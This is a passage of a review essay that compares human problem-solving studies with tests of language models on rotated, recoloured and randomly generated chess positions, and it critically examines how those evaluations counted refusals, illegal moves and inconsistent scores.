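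That comparison is weak support, since only six people used pencil and paper and they were slower than Hayes and Simon's solvers. Those with a mouse also tried more than twice as many moves, so they may have found the answer by exploring more. Still, the disagreement shows that the missing-model explanation can be worth taking seriously for people too. If Lewis and Spoor are right, the solvers lacked a model of the monster puzzle at first, then within the hour built one or found a substitute on the screen.

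### Rules built into the objects

If memorised rules make the monster puzzles hard, a puzzle should become easier when the objects rule out illegal moves. Zhang and Norman call such rules and information external representations, because they are in the world and the solver doesn't have to remember them. They gave 18 students three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, all with the same three rules and presented as the work of a waitress in an eccentric restaurant.

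In the first version, she moved oranges between plates, and the students had to remember all three rules. The second used plastic rings, called "donuts", on poles. The students could not take a ring from under another, so they had only two rules to remember. The third used stacked cups full of coffee. The students could not move a cup with another on top, and placing a small cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee, so they had only one rule to remember.

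The more rules the objects enforced, the less time the students needed and the fewer moves and errors they made. The difference between oranges and coffee was reliable, but the difference between donuts and coffee was not. Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember, even though each student had recited those rules twice without a mistake before starting. Being able to state a rule did not guarantee that students would follow it while busy with something else, so a language model that can explain a notation and then misapplies it is making a kind of mistake that people also make.

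The objects may also have hinted at the solution. A good strategy is to get the smallest object to its destination first, and students did this in 16 of 18 games with coffee cups, 11 of 18 with oranges and 10 of 18 with donuts. Success with a helpful display is therefore weaker evidence of what the solver has in mind, for the same reason that a successful probe is weaker evidence when the model is given the chess board as a grid.

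In another experiment, which came close to a pure re-encoding, Zhang and Norman had 36 students keep all the rules in memory and changed only what represented the discs and the pegs. They tested all nine combinations of size, colour and location. In one version, for example, the discs became three cylinders stacked on a rod, and the pegs became the colour each cylinder showed at the front. Students solved the puzzles faster and with fewer errors when location represented the discs or the pegs than when size or colour did.

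Solving one version of a problem does not immediately help people solve the next. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had trained on a Move problem had no advantage on their first attempt at a Change problem, and an advantage appeared only by the third attempt. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?* (2000), Gunzelmann and Blessing had 37 people solve 12 problems in each of three versions. People got faster from one version to the next, but only two could accurately say what the versions had in common. Gunzelmann and Blessing attribute most of the gain to general strategies. A person can therefore understand one puzzle well without using that understanding on another with the same structure.

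### Digits, letters and upside-down pages

Practice can also produce great skill that works for only one kind of material. In the late 1970s, William Chase and Anders Ericsson trained a student, Steve Faloon, to repeat random digits read to him at one per second. Ericsson recalls him as a typical undergraduate in *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* (Nautilus), and his initial span of seven digits was ordinary. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he reached 70 digits after about 200 hours of practice over 18 months. He had reached 79 by the time Ericsson, Chase and Faloon published *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980).

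Faloon was a good long-distance runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sensible time, he turned it into an age or a date. For example, he remembered 893 as 89.3, the age of a very old man. He arranged the groups in a hierarchy so that he could recall them in order. Chase and Ericsson taught the same system to another runner, who improved slightly faster than Faloon had.

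After three months of practice, the experimenters switched him to letters for one session, and his span dropped to about six consonants. Nobody seems to have measured his letter span at his peak, when he could recall 79 digits, but he memorized digits as running times, which gives little reason to expect that his letter span had grown.

Chase and Ericsson concluded that Faloon's short-term memory had not grown. The switch to letters had therefore correctly shown that his digit span did not reflect an exceptional memory in general. This partly supports the critics of language models, because a change of material can expose a skill that is narrower than it looks. But a narrow skill can still be real. By the end of his training, Faloon could recall about 80% of the digits from an hour's session after it was over.

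Random consonants are new material, however, and not the old digits in another notation. Upside-down text is a cleaner case, because the words stay the same and only their appearance changes. Kolers (1968), in *The recognition of geometrically transformed text*, had 32 students read pages aloud in eight orientations, one page of each per day for eight days. "Inverted" pages were flipped top to bottom, like a reflection in water. Reading time followed the curve

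T = kD<sup>−a</sup>

where D is the number of days, k is the time on the first day, and a measures how fast the reader improves. For inverted text a was 0.30, the highest of the eight, and for normal text it was 0.03. On the eighth day, then, an inverted page took about 54% of the time it had taken on the first, and a normal page about 94%.

Eight pages of about 310 words each cannot teach anyone English, so the recovery is a sign of narrow coverage. The same was true of the chess player who got used to a grid of letters within an hour. Recovery would be weaker evidence of this in the monster puzzles, where solvers may have been building the underlying knowledge as they worked.

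With more practice, readers recovered further. In *Memorial consequences of automatized encoding*, 12 undergraduates read as many as 160 inverted pages, and their speed approached that for normal text. In a later experiment, *Learning to read upside-down*, seven volunteers practised for 30 half-hour sessions over ten weeks. They gained 35 words per minute on average, according to Scientific American's *To Patch a Visual Gap, Turn that Text Around*, but training only partly removed their difficulties. Before training, they had been especially slow on long words, as one would expect if they were working the letters out piece by piece.

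Some of the improvement may also come from remembering particular pages. In *Reading a year later*, Kolers (1976) retested six students 13 to 15 months after they had learned to read inverted text. They read pages they had seen before faster than new ones, so testing whether someone has learned the encoding itself requires new material.

An experimenter also cannot tell how hard a re-encoding will be from how simple it is to describe. In Kolers' first experiment, the two easiest changes were rotating the page 180 degrees and mirroring each letter in place, but combining them produced the hardest text of all.

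### When the solver never succeeds

Someone who doubts that language models have world models could accept all of this and still argue that a system that never solves the disguised problem is different from people, who usually solve it in the end. In Lewis and Spoor's experiment, most of those with a mouse solved Monster Change in under 15 minutes, and two needed almost the whole hour.

This objection is sound. The human results can explain slow progress and many errors along the way, but not why a system that has the rules, enough time and some practice would make no progress at all. Even in people, trouble with a changed display may reflect a lack of understanding. Gobet and Simon mention the psychologist Max Wertheimer's finding that children who had seen how to work out the area of a parallelogram had difficulty when the figure was flipped and rotated. Some of them may have learned the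 steps without seeing why they worked.

But whether a system can "never" solve a problem depends on what the tester allows. When the monster solvers made an illegal move, they had to take it back and reread the rule, and they learned from doing so. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so anything it learns during the problem has to come from the text in its context. If it gets one attempt, with no feedback and no space to write out intermediate steps, its wrong answer is comparable to a person's first few moves in Monster Change, which were often illegal.

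## Rotated, mirrored and re-described chess positions given to language models

In a December 2025 study, Hu and colleagues tested whether language models would give the same judgement of who was winning a chess position when the board was rotated, mirrored, recoloured or described in words. Most of the models had one attempt at each position and no space to write out intermediate steps. Hu and colleagues later revised the study, counting the results differently and reaching different conclusions about the models.

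### Checking answers without knowing the right one

Nobody knows the exact value of most chess positions. Engines estimate it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +300 means White is ahead by about a knight or a bishop. A tester can't mark an answer of +40 as right or wrong without trusting an engine.

In 1998 the computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed metamorphic testing as a way around such problems. The tester gives a program two inputs whose correct answers are related in a known way, and checks whether the program's answers are related in the same way. For example, the sine of 37 degrees equals the sine of 143 degrees. If a program returns different numbers for the two, the tester can tell that it has made a mistake without knowing either value.

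Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write the general rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where f is the system, P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Passing proves much less, since a program that scored every chess position as 0 would satisfy all the relations below.

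Let E(P) be White's advantage in position P, and let P′ be the position after a change. The table shows each change applied to the rook endgame from the first section, `r5k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/3R2K1 w - - 0 1`.

| Change | The example becomes | Required relation | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 180 degrees | `1K2R3/8/8/8/8/8/8/1k5r w - - 0 1` | E(P′) = E(P) | Boards without pawns or castling rights |
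| Left-right mirror | `1k5r/8/8/8/8/8/8/1K2R3 w - - 0 1` | E(P′) = E(P) | Boards without castling rights |
| Colour swap | `3r2k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/R5K1 b - - 0 1` | E(P′) = −E(P) | All boards |
| FEN to prose | White pieces: King g1; Rook d1. Black pieces: King g8; Rook a8 (and so on) | E(P′) = E(P) | All boards |

In the colour swap, White and Black exchange pieces, the board is flipped top to bottom so that pawns still move the right way, and the turn passes to the other player. The score changes sign because it is always given from White's point of view. The prose version lists every piece with its square, then the castling rights and move counters, so it loses no information and counts as a re-encoding. The other three changes are symmetry transformations.

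Rotating a chess position by a half-turn reverses the part of the FEN string that describes the board. FEN lists the 64 squares in a fixed order from a8 to h1, and the half-turn swaps the first square with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on through the list. In `r5k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/3R2K1`, the White rook on d1 is on the 60th square, so it moves to the 5th, which is e8. The whole string becomes `1K2R3/8/8/8/8/8/8/1k5r`.

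A programmer could undo the rotation with one command, but the rotated string has White's pieces near the start, where FEN normally has Black's. The mirror and the colour swap both keep Black's pieces near the start. The mirror reverses each rank but leaves the ranks in order, and the colour swap puts Black's new pieces where Black's old ones were.

### Six models and 500 pairs per test

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast on 500 pairs of positions for each change. They asked each model to check first whether the position was legal. If it was, the model had to return a score in centipawns and White's chance of winning; if not, it had to leave the score blank and explain the error. A pair counted as consistent if the two scores fitted the required relation to within 300 centipawns.

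The table gives the percentage of all 500 pairs that were consistent.

| Model | FEN and prose | Mirror | Colour swap | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.4 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4 | 65.2 | 75.4 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88.2 | 71.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.8 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54.2 | 42.8 | 34.0 | 10.6 |

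Every model did best when positions were changed from FEN to prose and worst when they were rotated. Kimi gave consistent scores in all 441 FEN-and-prose pairs where it scored both versions, and failed the other pairs because it left at least one version unscored. Gemini and Grok were unreliable on every type of change, so their low figures for prose may have little to do with the switch from FEN.

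In one colour-swap pair, Stockfish scored the original position at −447 and the swapped one at +425, so Black's advantage had become White's, as it should. Claude answered −450 both times, which violates the relation even though its first score was close to Stockfish's. Kimi made the same mistake, answering −280 both times. DeepSeek answered −150 and then +150, which satisfies the relation exactly, although both scores are much too small in magnitude.

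### Averages and refusals

The first version of the study compared the models by the average difference between the two scores of a pair. The difference on rotated boards averaged 627 centipawns for Claude and 2,531 for GPT-5.1. Yet GPT-5.1 was the second most accurate of the six models when judged against Stockfish. Hu and colleagues called this a paradox and suggested that GPT-5.1 had memorised standard positions without grasping the geometry of the board. They described Claude and Kimi as robust reasoners.

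But an average difference needs a usable score for both boards. The revised version counts what happened to all 500 rotated pairs:

| Model | Consistent | Inconsistent | Mate-level score | At least one board unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 178 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 210 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 345 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 272 |
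| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 387 |

A mate-level score is above 10,000 centipawns for either side, which in this test amounts to a claim of forced checkmate. Stockfish found no forced checkmate on any of these boards at the search depth used.

Of the 500 pairs, GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 and Claude in only 48. Averaging only those pairs makes Claude look far more stable, because it excludes the roughly 90% of pairs in which Claude claimed a checkmate or gave no score. Over all 500 pairs, the two models were about equally bad. The paradox disappears in the revised version, where, apart from rotation, the more accurate models were also the more stable ones, with Claude and GPT-5.1 alternating between first and second place.

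The new counts can mislead in the other direction. A model that claimed a forced win for White on both boards of a pair exaggerated twice, but its two answers agreed. Claude's 3.2% may therefore overstate how much the rotation affected it. This problem doesn't apply to GPT-5.1, which gave ordinary scores to most pairs, and in nearly all of those pairs the two scores disagreed.

The six models left the score blank in 1,367 of their 3,000 answers about rotated boards, compared with 355 for the same boards before rotation. In 818 of the 1,367 cases, the model wrongly reported an extra king. In some of the error messages, the models put kings on squares that had none or gave them the wrong colour. These models seem to have misread the board before judging it.

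The wording of the prompt may partly explain why so many messages mentioned kings. Its list of possible violations began with several kings of the same colour, so a model that treated the string as unusual could have repeated the first item. The wording doesn't explain why refusals were almost four times as common after rotation, because the prompt was the same for the original and rotated boards.

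Grok's refusals to score a position had little to do with whether the position was legal. In a separate test, it scored 222 of 500 illegal positions, such as boards with a pawn on the first rank, but it left at least one board unscored in 387 of the 500 rotated pairs, all of them legal.

### Why prose did less harm than rotation

Rewriting FEN as prose had little effect on four of the six models, while rotating the position made all six perform much worse. Prose changes almost every character the model receives, whereas rotation keeps the same notation and characters and only reverses their order. If models failed whenever the text looked different, prose should have lowered their performance at least as much as rotation did.

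Training coverage is a better explanation. In ordinary games White's king usually stays near the bottom of the board and Black's near the top, and rotating the board by a half-turn swaps them. Mirroring the board left to right moves the kings to the other side but keeps them on their usual ranks, and it had a much smaller effect. Chess masters also lost only a fifth of their recall on mirrored boards. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to read FEN in its usual form, with Black's home ranks first, and can't connect the reversed string to the position it came from.

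The narrow-coverage explanation is about new encodings, so it does not fully fit this result. FEN is familiar to these models, and under that explanation they should have coped with a strange position written in it. They did not, which counts against a general ability to build a board from any FEN string, at least when a model must answer at once. The result is compatible with a local world model that works only for ordinary boards.

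The good results with prose also don't prove that the models turned both versions into the same internal board. The positions in that test came from the openings of ordinary games on Lichess, a chess website. Most openings are fairly even, so a model that gave every opening a score near zero would nearly always pass. Lists of pieces and squares are also common in chess writing, so both encodings were probably in the models' training data.

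Language models can make more errors in a less familiar notation. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) found that models made fewer illegal moves when they wrote moves in the algebraic notation of chess books than in the UCI format used by engines. It suggests that this is probably because the chess text on which models train uses algebraic notation more often.

Hu and colleagues used prose only for the openings, never for the rotated boards. A prose description names each piece's colour and square, which a model reading FEN has to work out from a letter's case and its place in the string. Testing the models on prose descriptions would show whether they have trouble with rotated boards because of the FEN or because the positions are unusual.

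### Strange boards and silent answers

The boards were unusual even before rotation, because Hu and colleagues made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. Comparing refusals on the same boards before and after rotation (355 and 1,367) partly accounts for this. But rotation might hurt performance less on pawnless endgames from real games, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

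In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original board had castling rights that the rotated board could not have, so the two were not exactly equivalent. But Stockfish's scores for the two boards in each of these pairs differed by at most 80 centipawns. A model that judged positions well would therefore still have passed the 300-centipawn test, so the lost castling rights can't explain the collapse.

The fixed threshold is a more serious problem. Scores of +2,000 and +2,400 count as a failure, though both mean that White is winning easily, while scores of 0 and +250 count as a success, though they mean quite different things. Random play often leaves one side far ahead, so the test was probably stricter for the rotated boards than for the level openings used for prose. The refusals do not depend on the threshold, which is another reason to give them more weight than the scores.

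Each model was given each position only once, so some of the differences may be random variation between calls. More importantly, five of the six models answered without first reasoning in writing. The prompt asked for only the result and told the models to do any checking silently. Those five could not work through the rotated string square by square in writing, even if doing so would have let them read it.

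In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), language models play against Stockfish. The reasoning models received plain FEN, but the non-reasoning version of Grok received a grid because non-reasoning models spent tokens working out the position from FEN. This fits the idea that translating the notation takes extra work.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason before answering, but only 3.6% of its rotated pairs were consistent. That is some evidence that reasoning was not enough to make its answers consistent, but Gemini was also weak on the other tests, and 144 of its calls used up the 8,000-token limit without producing an answer. Measuring the effect of reasoning would require running the same model with and without it.

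### Chess engines also break these relations

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a chess engine explicitly stores the contents of every square, whereas a language model's ability to keep track of the pieces has to be demonstrated. Engines are therefore a useful control. If they also give different scores to equivalent positions, then different scores alone can't show that a language model has no record of the board.

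Chess engines sometimes score equivalent positions differently. *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues, 2023) tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation tried. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search, on 200,000 pawnless boards. They rotated or reflected each board in several ways and recorded the largest change in Leela's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The change exceeded 0.05 on 20.2% of the boards, but exceeded 0.5 on only 0.09%. In one of the worst cases they show, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated winning chances by as much as 69%.

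Leela was far more consistent when the two sides traded places. Its evaluation then changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of positions. This is probably because its network always receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the two positions give it almost the same input. The encoding does not build in rotational symmetry in this way, so Leela has to learn it or make up for it by searching.

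More search makes Stockfish's evaluations more consistent when a board is turned or reflected. Fluri and colleagues ran Stockfish twice with its older, hand-written evaluation function, once searching only 81,000 positions per board and once with a much larger search. Turning or reflecting a pawnless board changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 12.4% of cases with the smaller search and 1.2% with the larger one. Both runs used the same evaluation function, so the extra search must have corrected most of the discrepancies.

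Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), traced many of these discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Stockfish goes through the legal moves one by one, in an arbitrary order that changes when the board is mirrored. Once it has found a good move, it skips lines of play that can't change its choice, so the order affects which lines it explores. When the researchers made Stockfish examine corresponding moves in the same order on both boards, more than 95% of the differences on random positions disappeared at a search depth of 10 half-moves.

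At a search depth of 20 half-moves, move order exactly accounted for only about a tenth of the differences on random positions. On positions from real games, deeper search made violations much rarer. In a sample of 200 such positions, every pair of boards stopped violating the relation beyond some depth. On the original collection, which also contained random positions and checkmate problems, searching to 20 half-moves did not generally help. Martin and colleagues conclude that the violations are a normal effect of how engines search, not a fault in Stockfish.

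Chess engines also score equivalent positions inconsistently, so inconsistent scores are weaker evidence that a language model has the board wrong. A system can store the board correctly and still score it inconsistently because it searches too little, and a language model that answers at once resembles an engine that barely searches. But too little search does not explain why language models report extra kings. Stockfish does not find a second king where there is only one, and none of these engine failures came from losing track of a piece.

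### Newer models and other games

The six models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. No one seems to have published a repeat of the chess test on models from late 2026. Two other studies from 2026 tried rotation and reflection on games other than chess.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, after training it on a game with 5,478 possible boards, the same number as in noughts and crosses. Across all pairs of unfinished boards related by a rotation or reflection, the model chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. This rose to about 60% for pairs where each board had a single best move, on which a perfect player would score 100%. The model did no worse on groups of boards left out of its training, so something it learned carried over to new boards,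 but it still didn't reliably treat a rotated or reflected board like the original.

Go offers a better comparison with the chess result because its pieces have no home side. Rotating a chess position can put the White king on the eighth rank, where it rarely stands, but a rotated Go position is as ordinary as the original. If rotation harms chess models because it produces unusual boards, it should do little harm in Go. *TsuGO* (2026) gave language models problems about whether a group of stones can survive and asked for only the answer. The models' answers matched their original ones in 60.0% of cases after a 180-degree rotation, 64.4% after mirroring and 77.8% after a colour swap. But rotation did not make the models less accurate. They solved 40.0% of the rotated problems and 26.7% of the originals. This fits the idea that unfamiliar positions caused the trouble in chess, although the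 test appears to have used only ten problems and the models got most of them wrong either way.

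## Unfamiliar chess positions in the usual notation

A language model that only matches patterns in FEN strings, without a model of the board, should fail on strange positions even in ordinary FEN. The results on rotated boards in the previous section suggested this, but rotation also reverses the string. Pleiss and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by keeping the notation fixed, making the positions less and less like those of real games, and counting how often language models broke the rules.

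### Common, near-familiar and random positions

They used three sets of 500 positions:

- Common positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players.
- Near-familiar positions arise when each side plays ten random legal moves from the normal start. None of them appears in the database.
- Random positions have their pieces scattered over random squares, like the example in the first section.

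Each model received the FEN string and was asked for the best move, followed by a short reason. It had to give the move in both the algebraic notation of chess books and the UCI format. Except in one run of GPT-5, the models used the least reasoning their settings allowed. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves. The GPT figures come from the UCI answers and the other two from the algebraic ones.

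| Model | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

In algebraic notation, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all gave illegal moves in at least 70% of the random positions. The notation used for the answer changed the rate of illegal moves by a few percentage points, even within a single response. This may be partly because Pleiss and colleagues counted ambiguous moves as illegal, and such moves can occur only in algebraic notation.

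Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% needs a correction. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude wrote out its reasoning, against the instructions, and reached the 1,024-token limit. Nearly all of these answers counted as illegal because they contained no usable move. Excluding all 200 lowers the rate to 54.3%, though the positions where Claude wrote at length may have been harder than the rest.

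The moves also got worse. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to measure how many centipawns each move lost. In common positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per legal move, about a quarter of the loss from choosing legal moves at random. In random positions, none of the GPT models with little or no reasoning did better than random choice.

### Knowing the rules and keeping to them

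Pleiss and colleagues regard illegal moves as better evidence than bad moves. A good move may be harder for anyone to find in a strange position, and they accept that their three sets may differ in difficulty. But the rules for legal moves are the same in every position, and applying them takes no strategic judgement. They argue that someone who knows the rules should become slower on strange boards but not break the rules more often.

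They did not test people on their own chess positions. In an appendix they cite an experiment in which Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan asked experts and novices to detect double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once. The players saw either the usual chess symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed the players down, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time in either notation.

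This supports the argument, but only narrowly. Spotting a double check in a simplified task is much easier than finding a legal move among twenty scattered pieces. The grandmasters who forgot most of a random board after five seconds didn't have to make a move on it, so those results don't settle the matter either. People also sometimes break rules they know, as the students in Zhang and Norman's restaurant puzzles did.

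The argument also assumes that the player can slow down. A person can study a strange position for longer, but a model that must name its move immediately does roughly the same amount of computation before its first word whether the position is ordinary or bizarre. GPT-5 at moderate reasoning is the fairer comparison because it could reason for longer before moving. It used about 3,400 tokens on a common position, 11,800 on a near-familiar one and 17,000 on a random one. It made no illegal moves in the first two sets, and its illegal-move rate on random boards was 12%, compared with 65% at minimal reasoning.

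That is much closer to what Pleiss and colleagues expect of someone who knows the rules. They stress the remaining 12% because it persisted even with 17,000 tokens. Most of it comes from a single source.

### Kings in check

A player whose king is under attack must deal with the attack at once. In this position, with White to move, the Black rook on a1 attacks the White king on g1 along the bottom rank:

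`6k1/3R4/8/8/8/8/8/r5K1 w - - 0 1`

If White could ignore the check, the rook on d7 would have 14 moves and the king five. Only four of these 19 moves are legal. The king can move to f2, g2 or h2, or the rook can block on d1. A player who knows how every piece moves but overlooks the check and picks a move at random will break the rules about four times in five. The FEN string doesn't include whether White is in check, so the reader has to work it out by tracing the enemy pieces' lines of attack.

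Random placement often puts the side to move in check. This was the case in 54% of the random positions, 3.4% of the near-familiar ones and two of the 500 common ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and 0.9% of those without. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 99.3% and 87.8%.

The rules were the same in all three sets, but the sets did not test them equally. A model that did not understand check could have played legally in almost every common position, because the rule hardly ever mattered there. This weakens the comparison between common and random positions, but it does not explain the whole difference. When Pleiss and colleagues left out every position with a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in near-familiar positions to 51.7% in random ones. The other models' rates also rose, by varying amounts.

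Language models mishandle check in ordinary games too. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models play full games against each other. At every turn a model received the position in FEN and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal or badly formatted move, it could retry up to three times. The best Gemini 3 model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. A frequent mistake was leaving the king in check. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game.

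Most middlegames soon reach positions that no one has played before, so the Gemini result shows that a strong model can follow the rules in new positions that arise from normal play. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family, broke the rules in half of the random positions. But the two tests differed in more than the positions, since in the games the models used their normal reasoning settings and could see how each position had come about.

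### Misreading the string

A model may also give an illegal move because it has misread the position. If it treats a knight on d3 as being on c3, it can apply the rules correctly but to the wrong position. Unusual FEN strings could make such misreadings more likely. The tokenizer merges common runs of characters, so a random position may reach the network as a combination of tokens that was rare in training.

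Pleiss and colleagues argue that this possibility supports their case. In their view, a system that generalises well should fall back on reading the string character by character. That is a reasonable standard for generalisation, but failing it doesn't show what went wrong. A model could fail because it misreads the string or because it never learned the rules, and only the second would mean it has no model of the game. Pleiss and colleagues did not ask the models which pieces they saw, and they say that sensitivity to the input encoding remains untested.

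Other studies show that models misread even ordinary boards. In *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), GPT-5 with reasoning switched on scored 97% on eleven kinds of basic task, such as listing the pieces, detecting a check or finding all legal moves. Yet some of its wrong answers to harder questions came from putting a knight on the wrong square or including a piece that did not exist. Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts improved scores significantly. The FEN string already contained this information, so the gain must have come from making the position easier to read.

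In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used something close to a comprehension check, in which the model was given a square and had to identify the piece on it and list all of that piece's legal moves. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did this almost perfectly, but the 200 test items came from games rather than random boards. Kim and colleagues found that a smaller model's written commentary on games often misread the board, whether the position was given in FEN or as a grid, and included illegal sequences of moves. Training the model to write commentary made the misreadings much rarer.

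Nobody seems to have run a comprehension check on the random positions. Hu and colleagues saw models report kings that were not there on rotated boards, so models probably misread some random boards too. It is unknown how much of the 50 to 70% this misreading explains.

FEN itself is not the obstacle, because a network can learn to read strange positions from it. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters, built like a language model, on more than 500 million FEN strings, each with the best move according to Stockfish. They removed every position with an impossible set of pieces for a game without promotions, such as three White queens or two White bishops on squares of the same colour. Then they tested the network on exactly such boards, and on others it could not have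 met:

| Test boards | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions and puzzles | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5–97.0% |
| Up to 15 White knights and 4 White rooks | 90.2% |

The network picks a move without reasoning in writing first, and nothing restricts it to legal moves. It still played legally about 96% of the time in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. This is strong evidence that training on ordinary positions can produce rules that carry over to very different ones. It also counts against the idea that this kind of network can't avoid illegal moves on strange boards.

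The results are less impressive for the rules about check. On the boards full of knights and rooks, Black has only a king, so White can never be in check and the 90.2% doesn't measure whether the network follows those rules. In the puzzles with extra pieces, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that may not move because it shields its own king from attack. The network chose legal moves in the other 338 positions with a pinned piece. Its ability to find good moves also carried over less well than its ability to find legal ones. On the knight-and-rook boards, it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

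General language models have seen far fewer FEN strings than this network has, and those were mixed in with other text. They may therefore fail on random boards because they saw too little FEN in training, or because they learned the rules only for ordinary positions. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What the extra reasoning did

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 72%. The reduction was 77% in common positions, 85% in near-familiar ones and 65% in random ones. Per thousand tokens, the reduction was 22.5% in common positions but only 3.8% in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised.

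Their figures only partly support this. The largest percentage gain came in near-familiar positions, none of which appear in the database, so the model probably could not recall an answer for them. The largest absolute gain came in random positions, where the average loss fell from roughly 850 centipawns to 299, compared with about 51 to 12 in common ones. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, so much of the improvement on random boards came from making fewer illegal moves.

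Gain per token is also a doubtful measure. If a model has to work out where the pieces stand before it can look for a move, it will write more about an unfamiliar position and gain less per token, whether or not it relies on memory. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 was still weak on random boards, losing 299 centipawns per move, about the value of a knight.

In one random position, White was in check but had a pawn about to become a queen. Stockfish moved the king to safety and kept a winning advantage. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning missed the check and gave an illegal knight move. With moderate reasoning, it identified the check and captured a piece with the same knight, which was legal but turned a winning position into a losing one. The random player chose the same capture.

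### A small network with high scores

Researchers have also used high scores on chess puzzles as evidence that a language model understands the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this with KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the models it was compared with. KinGPT was trained only on chess positions and the best move in each, and it cannot explain a move or answer a question.

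On 600 positions from checkmate puzzles, KinGPT's best version found a correct move 84.6% of the time, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained on games, puzzles and chess websites. On puzzles covering 20 themes, KinGPT scored 70.3% and C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons in words before it moves, scored 53.6%. The second comparison is less exact because C1-4B's designers had not released their puzzles, so Tang had to draw a new sample.

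Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The results show that a model can do well on puzzles without any wider ability to talk or reason about chess, so a good score is poor evidence of one. But they do not show that KinGPT lacks a model of the board, because Tang did not examine its internal activity or test it on strange positions. A network built by Mészáros and colleagues learned from the same kind of data, and what it learned of the rules carried over well to such positions.

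How often KinGPT made legal moves depended heavily on its training data. On the checkmate puzzles, a version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, while a version trained only on positions from games between chess engines did so 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes the difference to the kind of position, but the second version was trained on only 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer, which could explain the gap just as well.

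The wording of the prompt mattered too. Tang added a line telling the models how many moves away checkmate was. With that line, RedPajama, the general model from which ChessGPT was made, gave legal moves in 3.1% of positions, down from 19.3%. The rate for OpenLLaMa, a similar model, rose from 5.5% to 20.0%. The line changed neither the position nor the rules, so for weak models at least, the rate of illegal moves partly measures how they react to the prompt.

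### Legal moves chosen to cause illegal ones

A test on 500 positions can miss rare errors. Balogh and Jelasity searched for errors using the adversaries described in the first section. They call a network sound if its reply is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one illegal reply proves it unsound.

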